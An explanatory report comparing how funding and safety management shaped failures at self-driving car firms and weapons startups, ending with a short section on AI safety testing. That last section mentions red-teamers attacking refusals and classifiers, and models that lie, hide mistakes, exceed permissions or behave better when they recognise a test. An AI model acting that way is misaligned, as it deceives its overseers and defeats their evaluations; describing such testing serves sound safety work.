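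NHTSA can use the crash reports to spot a defect, but they are a poor basis for comparing companies. NHTSA publishes them without the miles each company's cars have driven, and warns that several companies may report the same crash.

California regulates self-driving cars more strictly than Arizona and Nevada do, according to a law firm's post on LexBlog. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public, and it requires $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. In December 2016, Uber tested cars in San Francisco without a permit. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

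### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. Its operator was supposed to watch the road but was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

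| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car left a curve, after which an attentive driver would probably have seen her |
| 1.2 | The software recognized that a collision was imminent and held back the brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away |

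The software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Uber also had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the operators often saw people do so.

Uber had designed the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing dangerous braking. If hard braking could not prevent a crash after the delay, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, a problem Uber later solved by changing its radars' frequency. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

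That left the operator as the main protection. Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars. The NTSB found that people are very poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails. Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the footage, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

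Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job. Corbett (2018) reported in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that a manager named Robbie Miller had emailed executives days before the crash to warn that the unit needed a culture "rooted in safety".

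The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

Uber was still a private, venture-backed company at the time, 14 months from its stock market listing, and it owned the self-driving unit outright. Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, had called self-driving cars "existential" for the company. In November 2018, Business Insider published accounts from seven current and former employees of the unit, supported by internal documents. The employees said the unit's leaders feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close it, and wanted to impress him with a demonstration ride. The ride was due in April 2018, and the cars had been struggling to meet the unit's internal goals, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Matousek's *Uber employees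 were reportedly panicking*. Some employees could also earn large bonuses for reaching milestones quickly.

In November 2017, a product manager proposed a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for passengers at a planned public demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's emergency maneuvers, which can make a ride jerky. The timing suggests the two may be connected, but the engineers gave safety as their reason, because sudden braking can cause a crash with the car behind. Uber told Business Insider that only a few people had been eligible for milestone bonuses and that it had ended them.

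None of the NTSB's findings mentions a deadline, a bonus or a funding round. The closest they come is Uber's explanation that using one operator per car allowed it to put more cars on the road. If the employees were right, the most immediate pressure was the fear that the parent company would cancel a project that was behind schedule. This can also happen at an established contractor.

### Cruise's pedestrian dragging in San Francisco

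GM bought Cruise in 2016, when it was a small venture-backed startup. From 2018 GM let outside investors, including Honda and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, buy stakes in Cruise, and it gave employees shares in Cruise instead of GM. *Moonshots* (Wansley, 2022) describes SoftBank's deal in detail. SoftBank promised to invest more once Cruise's managers judged that the company was reasonably likely to be ready to run driverless cars commercially. The managers therefore had a financial reason to declare the cars ready. They did so in February 2022, but SoftBank never paid, and GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion the next month.

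The accident came more than a year later, on October 2, 2023, so Cruise could no longer have been rushing to meet SoftBank's condition. Employees still stood to gain if Cruise grew, but they did not have to wait for an exit because they could sell some of their shares every quarter under a program announced in 2022.

A human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the car then pulled forward 20 feet with her underneath, and she was seriously injured. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and was trying to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix the software.

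The next day, Cruise's staff met regulators and tried to show them a 45-second video that included the dragging. In three meetings, a poor internet connection kept the video from playing properly, according to the engineer Luu's notes on the inquiry. The staff did not bring up the dragging. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car had caused the accident.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Rogerson's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (2024) reports that the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. The firm concluded that nobody had intended to deceive regulators. The causes it listed, quoted in OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), were poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination, hostility toward regulators and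 a misunderstanding of Cruise's duty to be open with them. The list does not include a deadline or the employees' shares. But the firm was mainly investigating how Cruise dealt with regulators and the press, so its conclusions provide little evidence of whether Cruise had tested the software enough.

The Justice Department later took a harsher view than the law firm, whose inquiry Cruise had paid for. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion. Cruise had also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle a California case that could have cost it $1.5 million. It paid $112,500.

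These penalties add up to about $2.1 million, a small fraction of the more than $10 billion that GM spent on Cruise. Losing its driverless permits did Cruise far more damage. The California DMV suspended them three weeks after the accident, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. Carscoops reported that nine senior figures left, including chief executive Kyle Vogt, and that Cruise cut 24 percent of its staff. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would take to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

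### Patient investors

Wansley, who also co-developed the theory that venture investors push founders toward risk, sees Cruise as an attempt to avoid the short deadlines of venture capital. Wansley was general counsel of the driverless car startup nuTonomy from 2016 to 2019.

Wansley starts with a manager choosing between two projects. The slower one will earn more in the end, but the quicker one will look better when investors review progress halfway through. If investors cannot tell whether the slower project is going well, they may cancel it, so the manager chooses the quicker one. Driverless cars are an extreme case of the slower kind. They take more than a decade to develop and produce nothing like early sales or clinical trial results to reassure investors, so they are poorly suited to a venture fund's limited term.

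Several companies therefore adopted a structure Wansley calls a "venture carveout", a private company with one or two large corporate parents, outside investors and employees who own shares in it. Besides Cruise, Wansley's examples include Alphabet's Waymo, Ford and Volkswagen's Argo, and Hyundai and Aptiv's Motional. The parents are patient because they want the technology for their own long-term plans as well as a financial return. The employees' shares give them a reason to finish the product.

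This structure could help or harm safety, because a patient parent can pay for another year of tests, but employees with shares may still want to launch early. Wansley does not compare the companies' crash records. The parents' patience was also limited. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in 2022 after more than five years, and Uber, by then a listed company, gave up its self-driving unit in 2020 under pressure from shareholders.

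Even Waymo's outside investors wanted faster progress, and in 2021 they urged it to expand from the Phoenix suburbs to San Francisco, where it might build a real business, according to press reports that Wansley cites. Wansley considers this constructive advice. It also pressed Waymo to drive in a much more difficult city, although the company did not offer fully driverless rides there until 2022.

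### Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and TuSimple

Four other companies with different owners also have safety records, but the records are hard to compare:

| Company | Owner | Examples from its safety record | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Alphabet, with outside investors | Recalls in 2025 after cars hit gates and chains and passed stopped school buses | Drives only in selected areas |
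| Tesla | Public shareholders | NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2025, of about 2.9 million cars after reports of traffic violations | A human driver supervises almost all of the miles |
| Zoox | Amazon | Recall of 332 vehicles in December 2025 for crossing lane lines near intersections | Small fleet that opened to the public only in September 2025 |
| TuSimple | Venture investors, then public shareholders from 2021 | Federal inquiry after a truck hit a highway barrier in April 2022 | No American trucking operations in 2025 |

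Waymo has published the most useful crash rates. Its researchers studied 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver by January 2025, and estimated that the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Although Waymo did the study itself, others can check the crashes against the reports that NHTSA publishes.

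Even that distance was too short to say much about deaths. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the expected number for average drivers over 56.7 million miles is only 0.7. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the national average takes about 250 million miles without a death. Uber's single death is just as hard to interpret, because its cars had driven themselves for roughly 3 million miles, with human operators on board. Their true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.8 to 190 deaths per 100 million miles.

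Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. By October it had covered about 250,000 miles, less than 0.5 percent of the distance in Waymo's study. Tesla also kept its crash descriptions confidential in NHTSA's public data, so outsiders could not judge who was at fault. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported some crashes months late.

Listed companies can also reward fast deployment. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for chief executive Elon Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion. Its product milestones include a million robotaxis in commercial operation and 10 million subscriptions to Tesla's driver-assistance software, but none is based on crash rates. The milestones in startups' funding plans often leave out safety too.

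The four companies can't be ranked by their recalls either. A company that finds a software fault typically recalls every vehicle running that software, so the size of the recall mostly reflects the size of the fleet. Waymo's school bus recall covered about ten times as many vehicles as Zoox's recall in the same month.

TuSimple, a developer of self-driving trucks, fits the concern about venture funding most closely. It raised over $1 billion when it went public in April 2021. A year later, one of its trucks acted on an outdated command and swerved into a concrete barrier on an Arizona highway. Nobody was seriously hurt. Former employees told the Wall Street Journal that the company was taking risks in a rush to get driverless trucks to market, while TuSimple blamed human error. In 2024 it agreed to pay $189 million to settle a suit by shareholders, who accused it of exaggerating its safety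 record, among other things. But TuSimple was already public when the truck crashed, so any pressure to rush could have come from its new shareholders, its earlier investors or its own managers.

### Owners or safety management

The type of owner explains these records poorly. Serious problems occurred at a venture-backed company (Uber), a carmaker's subsidiary (Cruise) and listed companies (Tesla and TuSimple). Cruise and Waymo are the closest comparison, because both had a rich parent, outside investors and employees who stood to gain from the unit's own growth. Both ran driverless cars in San Francisco under the same state rules, but Cruise lost its permits while Waymo kept operating. This is only one pair of companies, and luck may have played a part, since Cruise's worst accident began with a human driver's mistake.

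Patient funding probably helps companies develop carefully, because doing so can mean giving up a product that is nearly ready. In the early 2010s, Google let employees use a car that drove itself under their supervision. It found them napping and putting on makeup at up to 56 miles per hour, so it canceled the experiment to work on cars that would need no supervision. A startup that needed to show a product before its next funding round might have found it much harder to cancel. But GM was patient too, and funded Cruise's work for more than eight years.

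Safety management is the explanation that best fits the accident record, and the strongest evidence comes from Uber. Within nine months of the crash, under the same owner, Uber restored the second operator, turned Volvo's emergency braking back on, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and created a safety department led by experienced staff. Uber could therefore have made these changes earlier without changing how it was funded. The changes did slow Uber down. It resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour; it had previously driven at up to 45.

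Investigators who look for weak management after an accident usually find some, and nobody has inspected the companies that avoided serious accidents as closely. Financial pressure can also weaken safety management. A company that wants more test miles for its money has a reason to drop the second operator, and one racing its competitors may put off hiring a safety manager. The NTSB found that Uber had done both, but did not explain why Uber had no safety manager.

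## Test and battlefield failures at weapons startups

Self-driving car companies mostly decide for themselves when their products are ready to release, but for weapons the military makes that decision as the buyer. It also runs or watches many of the trials and seldom publishes the results. Most public evidence about failures at weapons startups comes from journalists, who have obtained test summaries and videos or interviewed people who were there. They describe drones and boats that failed on test ranges, near soldiers and sailors, and in combat, but they rarely know how often the same equipment worked. In the one program where a startup and an established contractor have built similar aircraft for the same buyer, the only reported crash involved the established contractor's aircraft.

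### Anduril's drones, boats and rocket motors

In November 2025, a military plane over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida released an Altius, a winged Anduril drone that can scout or carry explosives. The drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, and a second Altius spiraled down in a separate test soon afterwards. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* bases its account of both crashes on an Air Force test summary and mentions no injuries. Anduril called them "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. It did not say how those flights had gone, and Reuters could not find out how many had failed.

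The Altius was already on sale by then. Anduril describes it as battle-ready and advertises that it can launch from the air. The company sent about 100 of them to Ukraine in 2023, and Taiwan's army received 131 Anduril drones in 2025. On the day of the Eglin demonstration, the Pentagon announced another Altius purchase worth up to $50 million. Officials had presumably settled the order before the crashes, so they may not have ignored them, but they did not wait for the demonstration's results.

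In May 2025, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's control software. More than a dozen stopped in the water and became a hazard to other vessels, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Crews worked overnight and were still towing boats to shore at 9 a.m. The Wall Street Journal obtained the Navy's follow-up report, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reprints part of the newspaper's account. Four sailors wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software at once.

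The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that large exercises combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for faults to appear. Stopping can be a sensible response to a command the software can't interpret, but a stopped boat among moving ones is also dangerous. The complaint about Anduril's representatives is harder to excuse as part of testing, because if the sailors were right, the Navy was running the exercise on bad advice.

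The Wall Street Journal also reported that an Anvil, an Anduril drone that rams other drones, crashed at a test site in Oregon in August 2025 and started a 22-acre fire. Palmer Luckey replied that the fire had covered 0.0002 percent of the site, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025). That would make the site 11 million acres, about a sixth of Oregon, so the figure is either wrong or includes the airspace around the site. Luckey also pointed out that Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base in California, has more than 200 fires a year with mature weapons. That is a better argument, though a base where marines regularly fire live ammunition should have more fires than a drone range.

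Anduril sent about 40 Ghost drones, which look like miniature helicopters and are used for scouting, to Ukraine early in the war that began in 2022. Four people told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian jamming. One person with direct knowledge said Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could throw the drones off course. Anduril said "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time. It delivered a redesigned model, the Ghost X, in December 2023 and says this version met new performance standards in Ukraine and in the U.S. government's jamming tests.

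Accounts differ on how well Anduril's Altius drone has performed in Ukraine. Press reports collected in the OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* say that Ukrainian forces stopped using Anduril drones that crashed and missed their targets. Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey said in March 2025 that the Altius had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Britain's defense ministry, which announced a £30 million contract to send more, said the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing secrecy laws, so outsiders can't check either account.

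An Anduril Ghost X drone also spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a U.S. Army exercise at Hohenfels, Germany, that began in January 2025. Reuters verified a video in which someone says they had predicted a disaster. Anduril blamed a rotor. An Army spokesman said that hard landings and system failures can happen when units experiment with new technology.

In the most recent of these failures, on June 26, 2026, a solid rocket motor exploded during a test firing at Anduril's factory in McHenry, Mississippi. Nobody is known to have been endangered. Popa (2026), in *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*, reports that the safety systems worked as designed and that the test stand took most of the damage. Anduril confirmed the explosion only after WIRED asked about it. Chief operating officer Matt Grimm then posted photos of the charred equipment and called the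 failure a routine source of data. Insiders said the program was already behind schedule. That would fit the theory that deadlines lead to hasty tests, but the explosion could also have been an ordinary failure unrelated to the delay.

### Boat collisions and propeller injuries

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. Two competitors, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had each built one of the boats. The Reuters reporter Jeans obtained videos of the collision. A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

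Saronic, BlackSea and the Navy declined to comment. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. L3Harris, an established contractor, supplied autonomy software for some of the program's boats. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused an L3Harris contract worth almost $20 million. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, and L3Harris defended the safety of its software. An accident that looks like a startup's failure on video can therefore involve boats from two startups, software from an established contractor and a Navy crew.

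Shield AI's V-BAT, a surveillance drone that takes off and lands vertically, has injured people twice. In April 2024, its propeller partly cut off three fingers of a U.S. Navy sailor who was helping it land. DroneXL (2026) reports that Shield AI then added new landing gear and warning stickers, and changed the drone so that nobody had to help it launch or land. A year later, Ryan Tseng, the company's head, called the drone a "radically better airplane." Reuters (2026) revealed that on May 12, 2026, during Shield AI training on a boat off Texas, the propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official and broke a third.

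Shield AI had earlier said that nobody who followed the trained procedures had been injured. But a former quality assurance manager had already warned of propeller strikes in a 2022 lawsuit, according to eWeek's *Shield AI's $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers*. Stickers and procedures work only if tired people on a moving deck never make a mistake. A guard, or a propeller that stops when someone comes close, would protect people even when they make mistakes, though either could add weight or cause new faults.

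Seapower reported that the V-BAT met every key requirement in a U.S. Coast Guard operational test, over four days of flights from a cutter. That result is compatible with an injury once in several thousand launches and landings, because four days is far too short to rule out a risk that small.

### Stark and Helsing in Europe

Two German startups, Stark and Helsing, make attack drones that dive into their targets and explode. In October 2025, Stark's drone, the Virtus, missed its target on all four strike attempts: two at Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya, and two in a German trial. In Kenya, a drone caught fire on impact after its battery malfunctioned, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary of a Financial Times report. In Germany, a drone veered off course and came down in a wood. The reports mention no injuries. Helsing's HX-2 hit five targets in the British exercise and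 17 in the German trial, according to Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)*.

Stark did not deny the crashes. It replied that "we have crashed a hundred times" and that this is how it develops drones, according to The Spectator Australia. Resilience Media interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the exercise for *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark*, which put the failures in the context of militaries that want to try the newest technology.

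German buyers remained interested. Within days, the Financial Times reported that Germany planned to spend up to €900 million on as many as 12,000 attack drones from Stark, Helsing and the established contractor Rheinmetall, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025). In December, General Carsten Breuer, the head of the German armed forces, said that Stark's and Helsing's drones had hit more than 90 percent of their targets in recent tests. According to United24 Media, he considered this good enough to start buying them. In January 2026, Stark and Helsing won orders of roughly €300 million each, ahead of Rheinmetall, according to DroneXL (2026).

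A drone with a 90 percent chance of hitting its target has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing four times in a row. So either Stark improved the Virtus a great deal in about two months, or the December tests were easier. The first would be a success for rapid testing. Breuer is a more reliable source than the company, but the reports of his remarks omit how many drones flew and whether anyone jammed them. If nine of ten drones hit, for example, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 percent.

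Helsing says its HX-2 drone hit close to 100 percent of its targets in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya, Militarnyi reports, citing *WELT*. At the front in eastern Ukraine, where Ukrainian troops were in effect doing the operational testing, it hit five out of 14, according to a Politico report cited by The Jerusalem Post. With so few attempts, the true rate at the front could have been anywhere from 13 to 65 percent, but if both figures are accurate, it was clearly lower than in the trials. Russian jamming is one likely reason.

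In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused further orders of Helsing's HX-2 drone. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) reports that the drone had trouble taking off and lacked some of the AI components meant to steer it. According to Zona Militar, only a quarter of the drones tested in combat took off properly. The information came partly from a German defense ministry presentation dated November 20, 2025. According to Kyiv Post, the presentation also stated that about 40 percent of the delivered HF-1s, an earlier Helsing model, were still in storage in Ukraine.

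Helsing disputed nearly all of this. It called Bloomberg's main source "unapproved and unverified" in The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders* and said that Ukraine's army had ordered more than 1,000 HX-2s. A Ukrainian drone commander told DW that the HX-2's speed and agility gave his crew a major advantage by making the drone harder to shoot down. Neither one crew's praise nor a presentation that its own ministry may not have approved settles the dispute. A drone that fails to take off mostly endangers the soldiers relying on it, who may have to try again within range of the enemy.

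### The case for failing early

Startups have a serious defense of these records, which is that frequent testing produces more failures but also finds more faults. Anduril says that more than 200 engineers carry out thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that "we do fail … a lot." Suppose a drone has a fault that causes a crash once in 50 flights. A company that makes ten test flights has an 18 percent chance of seeing the fault, while one that makes 200 has a 98 percent chance. The second company can expect about four crashes, which journalists may report, but it will also learn what to fix. The first will probably have no crashes in testing and leave a dangerous fault in the drone.

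A failure also costs less when it happens early. Faults found late in the F-35 meant repairs to finished jets, whereas a startup that crashes a prototype loses one cheap drone. If it developed the drone with private money, its investors bear most of that loss. Anduril says it has paid from its own research budget for engineers to work alongside Ukrainian units, collecting data and updating the drones. Under a cost-plus contract, taxpayers would have paid for much of this work.

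Defense programs were learning from repeated failures before venture capital entered the field. America's first spy satellite program, Corona, failed about a dozen times before it returned any film from orbit in 1960. *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*, an article in the conservative Daily Wire, argues that the United States has long built advanced weapons this way and that reporters misunderstand the process. Semafor similarly wrote that Anduril would be doing very well if the worst criticism of it were that its products sometimes fail in tests.

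Slow delivery can kill people too. If a working drone would save two soldiers a month, another six months of trials would lead to 12 more deaths, so the trials would be justified only if they prevented more than that. Anduril argues that troops are better off with "an 85 percent solution" now than with a perfect one too late. This argument is strong for Ukraine but weaker for the German brigade in Lithuania or an American unit in training, because an army at peace loses few soldiers by waiting, unless a war starts in the meantime.

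### Failures near people and evidence of repairs

The defense fits the rocket motor explosion best, because the motor was on a test stand, nobody was near enough to be hurt, and Anduril had not yet given it to troops. The defense fits the Eglin crashes fairly well, since the range was built for such tests, although customers already had the drone. Stark's misses also happened in trials, where an army was testing whether the drone worked.

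It fits less well when bystanders share the risk. The soldiers at Hohenfels and the sailors around the stalled boats were there to train or run an exercise, and the captain of the capsized boat was only towing. A military can reasonably ask its people to take part in experiments, but someone has to warn them what might go wrong and keep them at a safe distance. Schwarz's warning about who suffers for a startup's mistakes applies here.

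Learning from failures is hardest to defend when a fault appears after a sale. The first users of Anduril's Ghost drone in Ukraine found that it could not cope with jamming, which Russia was already using. The urgency of the war may justify sending the drone anyway, but a buyer told that it is ready for battle will take fewer precautions than one told that it is worth trying.

Early failure makes a weapon safer only if the company finds the cause, repairs it and checks the repair. In most of these cases, the public has little beyond the company's word for that:

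| Failure | Company's account of the repair | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost X crash at Hohenfels | Found the cause, then fixed it and checked the fix | The Army praised the drone's performance but wanted better power management in extreme cold |
| Navy boats that stopped | Fixed the software before testing resumed | None published |
| Altius crashes at Eglin | No public explanation of the nosedive | None published |
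| V-BAT propeller injury in 2024 | New landing gear, stickers and no human help at launch or landing | A second injury in 2026 |
| Virtus misses | Rapid testing and improvement, without naming a fault | Breuer's figure of over 90 percent |

Anduril gives the Altius drone as an example of a quick repair. It says a software fault made the drone's launch tube recoil in a way that looked dangerous, so it paused a demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone successfully two days later. Pausing was the right decision, but one successful flight is weak evidence of a fix, because a drone that still failed half the time would have a 50 percent chance of passing. If the fault had occurred in one flight in 50, Anduril would need about 150 flights without it to show with 95 percent confidence that it was gone. Alternatively, the company could recreate the conditions that caused the fault and show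 that it no longer occurs.

The V-BAT is the clearest case of an inadequate repair. After Shield AI's changes, sailors no longer had to hold the drone, but the propeller could still hit a hand. The Ghost X is the strongest example in the companies' favor, because soldiers kept flying it in the same exercise. Anduril says a brigade of the Army's 10th Mountain Division has flown it for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 flights.

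### The Air Force's drone wingmen

The closest comparison between a startup and an established contractor comes from the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is buying jet drones that fly alongside crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. In April 2024, the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build competing aircraft, the YFQ-44A and the YFQ-42A. The two aircraft have the same buyer and are similar in type and stage of development.

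General Atomics first flew the YFQ-42A by remote control in August 2025, as it does with all its new aircraft, to collect better data and reduce risk. Anduril waited until its YFQ-44A could take off, fly a planned route and land at the push of a button. Losey (2025) reports in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* that Anduril expected this to let it skip parts of the testing process. The drone first flew on October 31, which was 556 days after Anduril began designing it, according to Shephard Media's *Anduril's YFQ-44A successfully completes first flight test*.

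| | Anduril YFQ-44A | General Atomics YFQ-42A |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | October 2025, partly autonomous | August 2025, by remote control |
| Reported mishaps | Engine damage on the ground, August 2025 | Crash after takeoff, April 2026 |
| Pause after a crash | None reported | About six weeks |
| Production contract | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Progress by September 2026 | Test launch of an unarmed missile, first aircraft from the Ohio factory, flights with F-35s | Manufacturing under way |

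Anduril's mishap was minor. The Daily Wire reports that a nail damaged the engine and that someone noticed the damage after a ground run. A loose nail suggests careless housekeeping, but ground runs are meant to find problems before takeoff.

On April 6, 2026, a General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company and the Air Force traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. General Atomics updated the software and had resumed flying by May 21.

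General Atomics has patient owners and decades of experience with a successful line of drones, and it had chosen the more cautious kind of first flight. Its YFQ-42 still crashed because the autopilot was new. The company had designed it for this aircraft, its president told Aviation Week in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

The Air Force defended the crash much as a startup would. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the program, said it was set up to learn even from "failing forward." But Aviation Today (2026) pointed out that a single crash can halt testing when a program has only a few expensive prototypes. Here the Air Force had a second supplier. While the YFQ-42A was grounded, ordinary airmen rather than test pilots flew Anduril's aircraft from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Having two suppliers made it easier to ground one supplier's aircraft,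 which may help safety as much as either company's attitude to risk.

The Air Force is hurrying Anduril and General Atomics, as it hurried the makers of the F-35. It gave both companies production contracts in June 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). General Atomics already had several production-standard aircraft when one crashed in April. Anduril's aircraft first launched a missile in July, after the company had won its contract. The missile carried no warhead, and the target was simulated. The Air Force's operational testers watched another exercise that summer at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and their commander said such exercises could inform decisions "well ahead of the normal process" (Stassis, 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*).

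Anduril has moved quickly since then. The first aircraft from its new Ohio factory left the production line in late July, and by then General Atomics was manufacturing its own (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). By September, the YFQ-44A had flown in formation with F-35s, and Anduril had checked that bombs and other air-to-ground weapons fit it (D'Urso, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions*).

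One crash is too little evidence to rank the two companies. If their aircraft were equally safe and had flown equally often, a single crash could have happened at either company by chance. General Atomics also started flying two months earlier and may have flown more. The program may also be a poor test of venture funding. Anduril had billions of dollars from investors and a government contract to develop the aircraft, so it was under much less pressure than a startup with 15 months of cash. The comparison does count against the idea that a venture-backed company will always test worse, since a demanding buyer watched both companies and Anduril has no reported aircraft losses.

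### Missing flight counts and uneven scrutiny

Neither company has published how many flights or hours its wingman has flown. Startups that do give a total usually leave out the failures. Anduril says 13 Army units flew the Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours in a year. If the Hohenfels crash was the only one in that time, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.02 to 4.6 crashes per 1,000 hours, which is too wide a range to show whether the drone is excellent or poor. The Army spokesman's remark about hard landings and system failures suggests there may have been other crashes.

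Press coverage is an even worse guide to how often weapons fail. The OECD's database of AI incidents lists about 30 articles on Anduril's failures, but nearly all repeat the investigations by Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. Anduril complains that the stories rely on the same few events and seem to share sources. Its rivals would gain from leaks, but Reuters had an Air Force document on the Eglin crashes, and the sailors who wrote about the drone boats worked for Anduril's customer.

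Companies also differ in what they disclose. General Atomics announced its crash the same day, in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), while Anduril wrote about its Altius and Ghost failures only after Reuters had asked for comment. But a jet crash near an airport is hard to hide, and Anduril had already posted a video of another new drone, the Omen, crashing. Auditors and Pentagon testers publish a great deal about established contractors' largest programs and much less about their small drones. Comparing the Altius with the Switchblade, a small attack drone from the publicly traded company AeroVironment, would require obtaining test summaries and flight totals for both.

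## Safety testing at AI companies before a model is released

An army can refuse a drone that fails its trials, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can stop it from releasing a new model. The developer chooses most of the tests, runs them and decides whether the results are good enough. Some American states require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but developers there don't need a regulator's approval before release. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, whose investors include venture funds, had cut its testing time from months to days. Developers inside listed companies have hurried too, so competition probably explains more of the pressure to move quickly than venture funding does. Venture funding did, however, help create the competitors.

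### What testers look for

To check for dangerous abilities, testers might give a model hard problems in virology or ask it to break into a practice computer network. In a slower but more realistic test, one group of volunteers plans a laboratory task with the model's help, another group uses only a search engine, and experts compare the plans. A low score does not prove that the model lacks an ability. Better instructions or extra training can sometimes bring it out, so testers have to keep trying, which takes time.

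Other tests check the safeguards against misuse. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and often add a classifier, a separate program that scans conversations and blocks suspicious ones. Testers called red-teamers then try to get past both. A safeguard can also fail without anyone attacking it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's document of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

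Developers also test for misalignment, meaning behavior they did not intend. They might give the model a job in a simulated company and check whether it lies, hides its mistakes or exceeds its permissions. A model that recognizes the simulation may behave better than it would in real work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its assessment.

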